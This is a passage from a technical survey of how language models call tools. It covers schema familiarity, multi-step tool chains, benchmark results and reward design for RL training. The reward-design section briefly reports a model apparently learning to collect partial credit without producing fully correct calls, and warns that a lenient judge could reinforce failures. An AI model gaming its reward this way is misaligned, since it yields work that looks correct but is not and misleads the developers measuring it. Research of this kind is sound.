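This model could combine two changes it had practised separately, but practising seven changes didn't teach it to read schemas more carefully in general. Liu and colleagues did not repeat this test with RL, but they did test the RL model on the rewritten benchmarks. It gained three points on average with the altered schemas it had practised and 0.3 points with the others. Even with the practised schemas, the gains were much smaller on real benchmarks than in the simulator.

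### Names that a small model expects

If a model has trouble with a schema, the developer can change the schema instead of the model. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, do this by giving tools and arguments the names that a model would have chosen itself. Their method, PA-Tool, needs no training and works in three steps:

1. **Ask for names.** The model receives the description of a tool or an argument and suggests a name 32 times, with some randomness.
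2. **Count similar names.** Each suggestion scores one point for every other suggestion that is nearly the same. Two names count as similar if the number of single-character changes between them is at most 20% of the length of the longest suggestion.
3. **Choose the highest score.** If there is a tie, the winner is the name closest to the one that the model gives without randomness.

For suggestions s₁ to s₃₂, the score of a name is

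φ(sᵢ) = the number of j ≠ i for which d(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≤ 0.2 × ℓ

where d counts the character changes and ℓ is the length of the longest suggestion. Suppose an airline has named its search tool `skyq`, and the model suggests `search_flights` 14 times, `search_flight` 6 times, `find_flights` 7 times and `list_flights` 5 times. The longest name has 14 characters, so up to two changes are allowed. The first two names are similar and each score 19, while `find_flights` scores only 6. If the model's first choice without randomness is `search_flights`, that name wins the tie and replaces `skyq`. A simple program translates the new name back when the model makes a call.

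Lee, Song and colleagues call this score peakedness and use it to estimate how familiar a name is from training. To test this, they trained four models repeatedly on a set of tool descriptions and found that the scores rose with more training.

On MetaTool, renaming raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at recognising that no tool was suitable from 43.6% to 60.6%. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 78.7% to 88.3% on requests that needed several tools. On RoTBench, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right tool 68.6% of the time, up from 58.1%. The clearest sign that familiarity matters is that, with the new names, Llama-3.1-8B invented 80% fewer nonexistent tools on MetaTool, while its other kinds of error fell by only 19% to 24%.

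The new names were often clearer as well as more familiar. For example, PA-Tool renamed `Figlet`, a tool that turns text into large letters made of symbols, to `ascii_converter`. Three software developers rated the new names as easier to understand on average. When two people with software experience renamed the MetaTool tools by hand, Llama-3.1-8B did almost as well with their names as with PA-Tool's. Much of the gain may come from replacing obscure brand names.

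Better names also did little to help models complete whole tasks. On the retail part of τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, Llama-3.1-8B completed 9.7% of tasks before renaming and 11.1% after. Lee, Song and colleagues found that larger models gained less on average, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' simulator, where meaningless names had little effect on most models. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4.1-mini, which gained 12 points on MetaTool requests that needed several tools.

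### When an unfamiliar format works better

Coding tools are a good place to look for schema bias in stronger models because different companies' harnesses make the same edit in different ways. OpenAI's Codex uses `apply_patch`, which takes a block of text marking the lines to remove and add. Claude Code has the model quote the old text exactly and write its replacement. According to Simon Willison's blog (July 2026), OpenAI has discussed training its models to use `apply_patch` well.

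Can Bölük, who maintains a modified version of the Pi coding harness, compared these two formats with a third on 16 models in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, 2026). Each model attempted 180 tasks three times each, undoing small, artificial bugs in files from React, a widely used programming library. OpenAI's patch format was the worst for nearly every model. Patches failed 50.7% of the time for xAI's Grok 4 and 46.2% for GLM-4.7. Grok Code Fast 1 succeeded 6.7% of the time with patches and 68.3% with a different format.

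These results show how badly a format made for one company's models can work for another's, but familiarity doesn't fully explain the differences. Bölük invented the third format, so the models are unlikely to have practised it. It puts a short code beside every line of a file, and the model uses these codes to specify which lines to change. Most models did at least as well with it as with the old-text format, which many harnesses use. The new format requires less exact copying, which seems to have outweighed its unfamiliarity. The comparison may favour the new format somewhat, because Bölük designed it and tested it on small repairs, which need the precise line references it provides.

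A later and much smaller experiment in *The Minutiae of Tool-calling* (Bölük, 2026) suggests the same thing. Models had to find a five-digit door code through one of five interfaces. GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts with a tool that packed each position and digit into a single number, and in all 10 when it had no tools and instead wrote an emoji followed by something like `2=7`. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance, and Bölük prefers ordinary tool calls when there are ten tools instead of two. Still, a simple format can evidently work well even if no company has trained its models to use it.

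### Why newer Claude models invent fields

Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model, may have shown schema bias when it invented fields in its calls to Pi's edit tool. Surprisingly, the problem appeared in newer models. Ronacher also saw it in Claude Sonnet 5, but not in older Claude models or in the OpenAI coding models available for testing.

The failure depended strongly on context. A fresh request to edit a file did not produce it, and removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation halved the rate. Most of the evidence comes from one person's session, so its failure rate of about 20% can't be used to estimate how often Opus 4.8 makes invalid calls in general.

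Pi's tool takes a list of edits, each with two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Code's edit tool takes one edit at a time, with `old_string`, `new_string` and an optional field, `replace_all`. Ronacher suspects that newer models have learned to expect an optional extra field when they edit a file. Pi has no such field, so the model makes one up, using many different names across attempts, such as `matchCase`, `in_file` and `notes`. The invented fields appear just after the replacement text, which can be hundreds of tokens long, where the model must generate either a closing brace or a comma.

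Ronacher also hypothesizes that Anthropic now trains its models by RL in Claude Code or something very similar. If the training harness drops unknown fields, as Claude Code does, an edit with a stray field still receives full reward, so training does not discourage stray fields. The model would then get better at editing files without learning to follow a schema exactly, which a stricter harness requires.

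This is plausible, but outsiders don't know how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly, and no one seems to have published a controlled test of the hypothesis by early December 2026. A simpler explanation, that long text inside nested JSON is hard to write, can't be the full one because older Claude models handled the same tool without this problem. Nesting alone also did little harm in Liu and colleagues' simulator, although the values there were short.

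Liu and colleagues came close to testing the effect of a forgiving harness when they used RL to train two versions of Qwen3-4B on transactions. One version used software that rejected invalid calls, and the other used software that carried out the evidently intended action. They succeeded on 74% and 76% of transaction requests, respectively. On schema discovery, which neither version was trained on, the one trained with rejections reached 49%, while the other reached 8%, almost the same as before training. Explaining each rejection made no difference, since a bare refusal also led to 49%.

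So a forgiving harness can hide a weakness that appears only with another interface, much as Ronacher suggests. But these were single runs on a small model, and the forgiving version only failed to improve with the unfamiliar schema. Ronacher's hypothesis has to explain a decline, because newer Claude models did worse than older ones.

To test this directly, a developer could train two copies of the same model on file editing, one in a harness that drops unknown fields and one in a harness that rejects them, and then give both copies Pi's edit tool. If Ronacher is right, the first copy should invent fields much more often. Running this test on Claude would require access to its training, but anyone with a suitable session could test the other half of the explanation by adding a real optional field, such as `replace_all`, to Pi's tool and continuing the session many times with and without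 it. If the model invents fields because it tends to add an extra one, most of the invented fields should disappear when the real one is available.

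## Why are requests that need several tools harder than single calls?

Suppose the traveller now writes: "Book me the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Berlin on 12 March, and a hotel near the airport for the night I arrive." No single tool can do this, so the request is a multi-tool instruction. The model has to make several correct calls and also work out how they fit together:

| What the model has to do | In the traveller's request |
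|---|---|
| Split the request into calls | It takes two searches and two bookings, although the traveller mentioned no searches |
| Put the calls in order | The hotel has to wait, because a late flight might land after midnight and change the check-in date |
| Carry a result into a later argument | The booking tool needs the flight's identifier, which only the search returns |
| Revise the plan after a result | The cheapest flight may sell out before the booking goes through |

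Long prose also takes planning, but a model writing an essay has all the text it has written so far. In a request that needs several tools, the model may need a value, such as a flight's identifier, that is unavailable until an earlier call returns it.

### Four calls that depend on one another

NESTFUL is a test with 1,861 requests in which later calls generally use the results of earlier ones. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) describes NESTFUL's solutions as dependency graphs. Each call is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from one call to another if the second needs the first one's output.

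One request asks for the average of the numbers from 6 to 34 that are divisible by 5. These are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, so the answer is 20. The reference solution takes four calls:

```text
c1 = add(6, 4)       = 10 ──┐
                            ├──> c3 = add(c1, c2) = 40 ──> c4 = divide(c3, 2) = 20
c2 = subtract(34, 4) = 30 ──┘
```

`c1` and `c2` don't depend on each other, so they can run in either order or at the same time. `c3` has to wait for both, and `c4` has to wait for `c3`. The model also has to work out numbers that the request doesn't contain. It adds 4 to 6 because the first multiple of 5 after 6 is 10, and it can halve 40 because the average of evenly spaced numbers is halfway between the smallest and the largest.

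Suppose the model divides by 5 at the end instead of 2. The answer comes out as 8, which is wrong because `c3` is the total of only two of the numbers. Dividing by 5 is still a valid call, and it seems sensible because there are five numbers and an average is normally a total divided by a count. Neither call looks wrong by itself, so the mistake appears only when they are put together.

A wrong plan can also produce the right answer. A model that ignored the condition about 5 and averaged 6 and 34 would also get 20, and NESTFUL's main score would count this as a success because it depends on the final answer. If the range had ended at 33, this shortcut would have given 19.5 instead of the correct answer, which would still have been 20.

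Small models choose the right functions on NESTFUL far more often than they get the right answer:

| Model | Functions (F1) | Arguments (F1) | Whole sequence matches | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9% | 77.4% | 24.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.1% | 70.3% | 19.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.9% | 41.9% | 3.3% | 6.0% |

Qwen3-8B chose functions almost perfectly but still got about two-thirds of the answers wrong. It struggled mainly with the arguments, which include the links between calls.

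In NESTFUL, the model writes all its calls before any of them run, so it has to refer to their results by labels such as `$var1.output_0$`. In one published example, a model wrote `$var1.result$` instead, which refers to nothing. NESTFUL therefore tests whether a model can plan calls and refer to their results correctly, but not whether it can change its plan when a call returns something unexpected.

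### More computation before each token

Popescu and colleagues also tested whether extra computation helps with such links. An ordinary language model passes its internal state through its layers once for each token, while a looped model repeats the same layers several times, adding computation without adding parameters.

One request required the looped model Ouro-1.4B to turn a list of numbers into text and then clean up that text. With one loop, the model made only one call, to a function that wasn't available. With two loops, it made both calls, but the first still used an unavailable function and the link between the calls was wrong. With three loops, it wrote the correct sequence. Across NESTFUL, Ouro's success generally rose with the number of loops.

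The comparison with ordinary models is harder to interpret. After fine-tuning on the same data, Ouro-2.6B scored 83.0% on BFCL items that need several calls to one function, while Qwen3-4B scored 2.5%. But the version of Qwen3-4B that Qwen itself released scored 87.5%, so the fine-tuning probably didn't suit Qwen.

A fairer test compares the same base model with and without loops. On the same kind of BFCL item, loops raised OLMo-2-1B from 14.5% to 26.5% and Llama-3.2-1B from 14.0% to 31.0%. On items with one tool and one call, OLMo fell by about four points, while Llama rose by about 14. More computation per token seems to help small models coordinate several calls, but it can also help with single calls.

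### ToolLLM's tree of attempts

Qin and colleagues also needed requests that called for several tools for ToolLLM's training data. Tools picked at random rarely belong in the same request, so the team chose two to five tools from the same RapidAPI category or the same narrower collection. They then took up to three APIs from each tool for ChatGPT to combine in a request.

The usual method for such requests is ReAct, in which the model reasons, makes a call, reads the result and continues. Qin and colleagues found that a mistake could carry over into every later step, sometimes trapping the model in a loop of faulty calls, and that the model explored only one of many possible routes.

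With a tree search instead of ReAct's single sequence of calls, the model could give up on a branch at any point, return to an earlier step and try a different call from there. ChatGPT's average pass rate rose from 35.3% with ReAct to 63.8% with the tree search. Repeating ReAct until it had used the same budget gave only 44.5%, so the gain didn't come just from making more attempts. On requests that combined tools from one collection, the pass rate rose from 27.6% with ReAct to 62.8% with the tree search.

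These pass rates come from the lenient judge that later overrated ToolLLaMA, so the differences between them are more informative than the rates themselves. The method also works only where the model can return to an earlier step. An assistant can abandon a flight search and try another, but it can't go back to before it bought a ticket.

### A few general tools or many specific ones

How many calls a request needs depends on the tools available. In *Live API-Bench*, Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025) took questions about real databases and turned them into tool-use tasks with three kinds of interface. One offers a few general tools, such as filtering and sorting, which the model has to combine. Another splits these into a larger number of narrower tools. The last has a dedicated tool for each question, so one call is enough. Naik, Murthi and colleagues (2026), in *VAKRA*, extended this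 approach to more databases and tested newer models:

| Interface | Average calls needed in 2026 test | Best agent, 2025 | GPT-5.5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few general tools | 3.9 | 15% | 50.0% |
| More, narrower tools | 4.1 | 17% | 51.0% |
| A dedicated tool for each question | 1.0 | 50% | 70.4% |

The two tests use different questions, so the table is only a rough guide to progress. In both tests, models did much better when one call was enough. Unlike the interfaces in the previous section, these are not equivalent versions of the same action. A dedicated tool already contains most of the steps the model would otherwise have to plan, which is probably why it is easier to use.

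The older models were also bad at changing course. With the general tools, GPT-4o got stuck repeating a step in 54% of tasks, compared with 1% when it had dedicated tools.

Naik and colleagues traced where GPT-5.5 went wrong. Each row gives the share of requests that were still right at that stage:

| Still right after | A few general tools | More, narrower tools | Dedicated tools |
|---|---|---|---|
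| Choosing the tools | 86.6% | 60.7% | 92.8% |
| Naming the arguments | 83.3% | 60.1% | 92.6% |
| Filling in the values | 64.1% | 58.8% | 81.8% |
| Answering the user | 50.0% | 51.0% | 70.4% |

With nine general tools, GPT-5.5 usually picked the right ones but often gave them wrong values. With 26 narrower tools, most of its mistakes were in choosing which to use. Splitting the tools changed the type of mistake, but the overall scores were nearly the same.

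More surprisingly, the last row shows that even after making all the right calls, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to between an eighth and a fifth of the remaining requests, or slightly more. In the two settings that need several calls, Naik and colleagues classified 95.5% of these errors as statements that neither the question nor the tools' output supported.

### Carrying a value from one call to the next

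VAKRA also has requests that require a chain of two to five dedicated tools, with later calls depending on earlier results. GPT-5.5 completed 52.4% of these, compared with 70.4% of the requests that needed only one. Every other model lost more than half its accuracy as the chains grew longer.

Much of the difficulty lay in passing values along. On 790 chained requests, GPT-5.5 passed the right value from one tool's output to the next call 59.9% of the time. When the value came from a written document, it succeeded in only 16 of 58 cases, and the best model succeeded in 19. A document may also give the value in a form that the tool doesn't accept.

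Some of these failures may be due to flaws in the test. A language model wrote the chained questions by merging simpler ones. Three people rated a sample of 60 and judged 87% to be of high quality.

### Longer requests, similar tools and indirect wording

A request can need many tools without any of them depending on another. He, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, compared independent calls with chains, using 5,670 requests and 1,228 tools from RapidAPI. They wrote each request for independent calls in two ways. The plain version spells out what the user wants, such as hotels sorted by review score. The indirect version might ask only for hotels with a good record. These are the shares of correct final answers:

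| Model | Independent calls, plain wording | Chained calls | Independent calls, indirect wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% | 84.8% | 49.8% |
| Claude 4 | 90.5% | 81.3% | 51.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 90.2% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| o4-mini | 86.3% | 76.1% | 47.2% |

Chaining calls lowered these models' scores by 6 to 10 points, while indirect wording lowered them by about 40. Working out which calls a vague request required was therefore much harder for the models of 2025 than linking calls together. Part of the larger drop may come from the scoring, because a vague request can have several reasonable interpretations and the test has only one reference answer.

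The number of tools mattered as well. He and colleagues measured how often a model chose exactly the right set of tools, and this rate fell most steeply between three and five tools. Claude 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed fairly steady on requests that needed more tools, but o4-mini and Kimi K2 dropped sharply beyond seven. Some decline is inevitable with this measure, since a larger set gives a model more chances to leave out a tool or choose a wrong one.

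Models often confused similar tools, such as the search functions of Spotify and YouTube Music. They also chose tools by their descriptions without checking whether the arguments suited the request. Other models made unnecessary calls. One was asked about airports in Zurich and also fetched a list of every airport code in the world. The extra call wasted time but probably did no harm, although it counts as a failure under the measure.

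Searching for tools again after each result helped a great deal. When a retriever chose a short list of tools once, from the original request, Claude 4 picked exactly the right set for 3% of the indirect requests. When the retriever ran again before each step, this rose to 47%, about the same as when the prompt included every tool from the relevant field. A vague request may not mention a hotel, but once the model has found a late flight, it can mention one in its next search for tools.

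### Clues from earlier in the conversation

A model also has to track what has already happened. Chen, Song and colleagues manually examined the failures of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o on 200 of BFCL's multi-turn items. In over 70% of each model's failures, the model failed to use information it needed from earlier in the conversation. Less often, the model wrongly predicted what a call would do or failed to adapt its plan. In one case, it carried out the steps of a flight booking in reverse order. Some failures had more than one of these causes.

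Adding the missing information to the prompt just before the model acted, for instance by telling it which directory it was in, fixed 52.4% of Llama's failures and 60.9% of GPT-4o's. The models could often carry out the step once they were given the right fact, which they could have found themselves or worked out from the conversation.

The hints probably make the problem look easier to fix than it is. A person who had studied the failure chose which fact to supply, and knowing which fact matters is much of the task. Both models are old, and BFCL's multi-turn checker marks some good work as failed, so the exact shares may not apply to current models.

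### Do small errors multiply?

A common explanation for these difficulties is that small errors multiply. If a task has n independent steps, each with a probability p of going right, and one mistake ruins it, then

chance of success = pⁿ

VAKRA's figures allow a rough check. Almost all its chained requests need two calls, so squaring a model's score with one dedicated tool should predict its score on the chains:

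| Model | One call | Predicted for two | Observed on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.4% | 49.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.3% | 36.4% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.5% | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 47.5% | 22.6% | 32.7% |

The formula works well for GPT-5.5 and Gemini but greatly underestimates Claude and GLM. The single-call and chained questions were different, so even the close matches could be coincidence.

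Longer chains are a more demanding test. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a test from the API company Postman, uses simulated services, most of which have a series of 20 subtasks. In one subtask, a nightly job has failed because its access token expired. The model has to renew the token, fetch a reading and report it. To pass, it must leave the simulation in the right state and enter the right answer in a form with fixed fields.

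In one test, 19 models attempted single subtasks and chains of different lengths, five times each. On average, they passed 93% of attempts at single subtasks and 74% of attempts at chains of 20. The 74% excludes two worlds whose 20-subtask chains no model passed. The instructions for those chains omit some steps that the checker requires, although a reference solution does pass. Including them lowers the average to 61%.

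Independent errors predict only 41% for the clean chains. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of its attempts at single subtasks, so the formula gives

0.949²⁰ ≈ 35%

but it passed 72.7% of its attempts at chains of 20. That figure even includes the two worlds that no model passed, and without them it is 88.9%.

The single-subtask scores don't determine how often a chain will succeed. Suppose GPT-5.5 fails each of the 20 subtasks 5.1% of the time. If the failures are spread across as many runs as possible, every run fails, since 20 × 5.1% is more than 100%. If they all occur in the same runs, 94.9% of runs succeed. The prediction of 35% holds only if failures on different subtasks are independent.

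Wan and colleagues propose two reasons for the gap. One is that the checker looks only at the last subtask and any earlier steps it depends on, so a model can skip or fail other subtasks and still pass. The other is real competence, since a model that understands a world well enough to handle its early subtasks tends to handle the later ones too. Its failures therefore cluster together.

Selective grading could explain a lot. Successful runs on the clean chains took a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask, so a typical successful run can't have carried out all 20 subtasks separately. If only four subtasks mattered and each had a 93% chance of success, independent errors would produce a success rate of about 74%. The results are therefore strong evidence against independent errors over 20 subtasks, but not over the smaller number that a run needs. Wan and colleagues don't measure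 how much each reason contributes.

### The right actions and the wrong report

The models failed 219 of their 855 attempts at the clean 20-subtask chains. In 169 of these failures (77%), the simulation had reached the correct state and only the final report was wrong. The model had entered a wrong value, left out a field or never completed the form. Our traveller's assistant would make the same mistake if it booked the right flight and hotel but gave the wrong booking number.

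Two of the nine clean worlds account for 167 of these 169 failures. Models passed 4.2% of attempts at the long chain in one of these worlds and 17.9% in the other. The pass rate in the remaining seven worlds, calculated from these figures, is 92.5%, almost the same as for single subtasks.

So nearly all of the fall from 93% to 74% comes from two chains. Most models failed on the final reports in these chains, but the published analysis doesn't establish whether this was due to the length of the run, the difficulty of the question or unclear instructions about what to report. APIFlow-Bench has only nine clean chains of this length, so it is weak evidence that longer chains are harder in general.

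### Runs that break and recover

The formula pⁿ also assumes that one mistake ruins the task. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, tested this by finding the first call in each run that could not be carried out, for instance because it used an identifier that didn't exist yet. They compared several ways of organising the work. These are results for GPT-5.4 on 200 of BFCL's multi-turn items:

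| Method | Runs in which every call could run | Success after a failed call | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one call at a time | 69% | 0 of 61 runs | 61% |
| Following an unchecked plan | 47% | 88% of 106 runs | 94% |
| Following a plan that a model has checked | 94% | 0 of 12 runs | 94% |

With an unchecked plan, more than half of the runs contained a failed call, but nearly all of them succeeded in the end. Llama 4 Maverick was an extreme case. It made at least one failed call in 190 of its 200 runs with an unchecked plan, yet 148 of the 200 succeeded.

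In the averages that Rezaeian and colleagues report, the first failed call with ReAct came a little under halfway through the runs that had one, while with an unchecked plan it came only about 13% of the way through. Unchecked plans may fail so early because the model writes them before any call has run and has to guess details that only a result can supply.

Oddly, no ReAct run recovered on BFCL. Agarwal and colleagues studied other models on simulated multi-turn tasks and found that many successful turns included a failed call. On ToolSandbox, another simulated environment, GPT-5.4 recovered in 27% of its broken ReAct runs. How often a model recovers therefore seems to depend a lot on the environment and the test setup.

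Every call was executable in 95% of GPT-5.4's ReAct runs on the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, a newer version of τ²-bench. But no method raised the model's success rate above 51%, so most of the ReAct failures must have come from valid calls that did the wrong thing or from calls the model never made. Checking the plan didn't bring the same advantage on these tasks, perhaps because customers' replies soon made the plan outdated.

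### Succeeding every time

A model that can complete a task may not do so every time. Wan and colleagues had each model attempt all 467 of their tasks, both single subtasks and chains, five times. Every model scored between 85% and 92% when one success in five attempts counted as a pass, but scores ranged from 42% to 86% when all five attempts had to succeed.

The stricter count matters more for tools with lasting effects. An assistant can rerun a failed flight search, but repeating a booking that only appeared to fail might buy the traveller a second ticket.

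Failures are concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5.4-mini passed 68.5% of its attempts, and it passed all five attempts on 42% of the tasks. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have passed all five on only 15% (0.685⁵). The actual figure was higher because some tasks were much easier for it than others.

For the strongest models, the share of tasks passed all five times was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the share of attempts passed. When one of these models fails a task, it will usually fail the same task again, so random slips can't account for most of their failures. Some of the tasks they fail may be unfair, since no model ever passed 18 of the 467.

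## Which training methods help, and how much difficulty remains?

Tool calls should be easier to learn than prose in one respect, because a program can often grade them. A few lines of code can compare a call to `search_flights` with a reference call, whereas an essay has to be graded by a person or another language model, and either may misjudge it. During training, the developer usually has a reference call for every request, though a harness in everyday use has none.

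Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* that the next-token training used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) penalises a call whose arguments come in a different order from the example, although the order makes no difference. Reinforcement learning (RL) can use any check that produces a score, including one that accepts either order.

### Four attempts at one call

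Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, and Zhang, Dong and colleagues both trained models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several attempts at the same request. For the flight from Lisbon to Berlin, one training step would go like this:

1. **Sample.** The model writes four attempts, each with some reasoning followed by a call. Random sampling makes them differ.
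2. **Score.** A program compares each attempt with the reference call and gives it a reward r. The search itself doesn't have to run.
3. **Compare.** The software works out each attempt's advantage, A = (r − mean of the four rewards) / their standard deviation.
4. **Reinforce.** Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those of the others less probable. A cap limits how much one update can gain from changing these probabilities.

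The two methods differ in the reward. In *ToolRL* it is

R = R(format) + R(correct)

R(correct) = 6 × (points earned / points available) − 3

The format reward is 1 if the reasoning and the call have the required markers in the right order, and 0 otherwise. For correctness, when a request needs one call, the model can earn one point for the tool's name, one for the argument names and one for each value. Our call has four arguments, so six points are available, and R(correct) is the number of points earned minus 3. In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, the reward is 1 if the format is right and the call matches the reference exactly, and 0 otherwise.

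Here are both rewards for four invented attempts:

| Attempt | *ToolRL* reward | Advantage | *Tool-N1* reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 4 | +0.93 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 21 March instead of 12 March | 3 | +0.56 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Origin and destination swapped | 2 | +0.19 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Prose answer with no call | −3 | −1.67 | 0 | −0.58 |

With partial credit, this step makes a search for the wrong day more likely, because that attempt scored above the group's average. The problem shrinks as the model improves, because the same mistake would have a negative advantage if the other three attempts were all correct. The all-or-nothing reward never gives a wrong call a higher score than a right one, but if all four attempts are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the request.

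### Should the format earn a reward of its own?

Qian and colleagues tested several versions of their reward. These are the overall scores on BFCL:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Same maximum for format and correctness | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Gradual shift from format to correctness | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |
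| All-or-nothing correctness | 36.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |

Giving the format as much weight as correctness lowered all three scores. Gradually shifting weight towards correctness helped two of the models slightly, but switching suddenly after 30 training steps did worse than keeping the weights equal. Rewarding longer reasoning cut the smallest model's score to 33.2% and helped only Llama, by less than a point.

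When the reward gave more weight to format, the smallest model's accuracy on BFCL's standard single-turn calls stayed at about 78%, but its score for recognising that no tool fits fell from 56% to 16%. Changing the weights in a reward can therefore change how readily a model calls tools without changing how well it writes the calls.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that partial credit lowered accuracy. Their 7B model scored 84.8% on BFCL's single-turn calls with an all-or-nothing reward. It scored 83.7% when a correct format alone earned 0.2, and 82.6% when the right tool name earned another 0.2. They suspect that the model learned to earn partial credit without getting the whole call right. But dropping the requirement to write reasoning in a set format also lowered the score, to 81.9%. Requiring the format for any reward therefore seems to work better than rewarding it separately.

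The two studies reach different conclusions about partial credit, perhaps because they gave it for different things. *ToolRL* gives credit for each correct value. In the partial-credit version of *Tool-N1*, a call with three of four values right received no more credit than a call with none right. The models in *ToolRL*'s comparison were also smaller, so they probably wrote fewer perfect calls. Under an all-or-nothing reward, more of their groups would then have had no perfect call, leaving the models nothing to learn from in those groups.

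### Where checking gets difficult

To learn longer tasks, a model needs an environment to practise in. For example, a model learning to book flights needs a database that marks a seat as sold once the model has bought it. *MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two practical problems with providing such environments. Each of several hundred simultaneous attempts needs its own isolated copy, and expensive processors sit idle while slow tools respond.

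Rewards also become sparse, because the score may come only at the end. Suppose a model completes a long booking task 1% of the time. In a group of four attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, so with an all-or-nothing reward about 96% of groups provide no training signal. When an attempt does succeed, GRPO applies one advantage to the whole attempt, so it reinforces an unnecessary search for a return flight along with the booking.

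A longer task can also have many correct solutions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, therefore combine two checks:

R = α × R(calls) + (1 − α) × R(state) − γ × P(length)

R(calls) measures how well the calls match a reference sequence, R(state) compares the final state of the database with the reference, and P(length) penalises unnecessarily long sequences. A flight search doesn't change the database, so R(state) alone can't show whether the model searched correctly. R(calls) alone would penalise a model for checking the hotel before the flight, even when either order works. Weighting R(calls) and R(state) equally gave the best results on BFCL, and using either one alone did worse.

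When no program can check the result, a language model can judge it instead, but tool training then loses much of its advantage over training to write prose. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared the judge in their Gecko simulator with BFCL's official checker. The judge accepted 12.5% of failed solutions. It rejected 3.3% of successful ones when the tools were real and 8.7% when they were simulated. In RL, such a judge would reward one failure in eight, and training could make those failures more common.

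### Generating places to practise

In *EnvFactory*, language models build the environments. One searches online for real services and drafts a set of tools, another writes the database and the code, and a third tests them and reports errors until the tests pass or the revisions reach a set limit. This produced 85 environments with 842 tools.

Xu and colleagues then generated tasks by choosing tools that fit together. If a tool needed a hotel's identifier, which a user wouldn't know, the program first added a tool that returns it. A language model wrote a request based on the chosen tools and made it less explicit, for instance by leaving out steps the assistant should work out. This produced 1,622 conversations for SFT and 953 for RL.

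Training on them in that order gave these results for two Qwen3 models:

| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 85.2% | 85.5% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 33.5% | 48.5% | 41.3% | 49.0% |
| MCP-Atlas, tasks with real MCP servers | 4.1% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| τ²-bench | 25.3% | 30.1% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| VitaBench, tasks such as deliveries and travel | 7.7% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 18.7% |

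Multi-turn scores rose a lot, while single-call scores barely improved, probably because these models already wrote single calls fairly well. But on the telecom part of τ²-bench, the 8B model's score fell from 21.9% to 13.2%.

Training on more environments helped, although going from 75 to 85 added less than going from 50 to 75. But the number of environments doesn't alone determine the gain. Training on 526 environments from Agent World Model, a rival set, raised the 8B model's multi-turn BFCL score by only one point. EnvScaler, with 191 environments and 11,572 tasks, raised it to 51.9%, above *EnvFactory*'s 49.0%. *EnvFactory* achieved a similar result with much less data, but at 8B its lead in the overall average was under one point.

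Developers can simulate tools without writing code for each one by having a language model generate the responses. *ParaAgent* (2026) describes a simulator built from 50,011 real tool interfaces and trained on 241,949 real pairs of requests and responses. It rejects invalid calls with fixed rules, uses the language model to answer valid ones, and reuses earlier responses to save computation. The simulator may produce a response that the real tool would never return, and the model being trained would then learn from it.

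Simulated feedback can also help without any training. Rehearsing in Gecko before using the real tools raised GPT-4o's average on a selection of BFCL categories from 76.9% to 84.6% and GPT-5's from 61.9% to 66.1%.

### Imitation or trial and error?

RL's advantage over SFT is less clear than the first results suggested. In *ToolRL*, SFT on about 4,000 examples lowered Qwen2.5-7B's BFCL score from 42.0% to 36.5%, while RL on the same examples raised it to 58.4%. But for Llama-3.2-3B, the two methods tied at 44%. In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, a model trained with RL on 5,518 examples scored 83.2%, and one trained with SFT on the same examples with written reasoning scored 82.7%.

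Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, compared the methods on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three sets of tool calls. They ran SFT with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. SFT was the best method in 15 of the 18 cases where the training and test examples came from the same set. When the examples came from different sets, RL did better in 29 of 54 comparisons, but its average lead over SFT was less than a point, and it used much more computation per example.

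At 4 billion parameters they also tried ordinary SFT, which changes all the parameters. The table shows how many examples each version got exactly right on new examples from its own training set:

| Training and test set | Untrained | Ordinary SFT | SFT with LoRA | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| ToolACE | 28.1% | 22.8% | 30.4% | 25.5% |
| Glaive | 45.3% | 44.1% | 47.6% | 46.1% |

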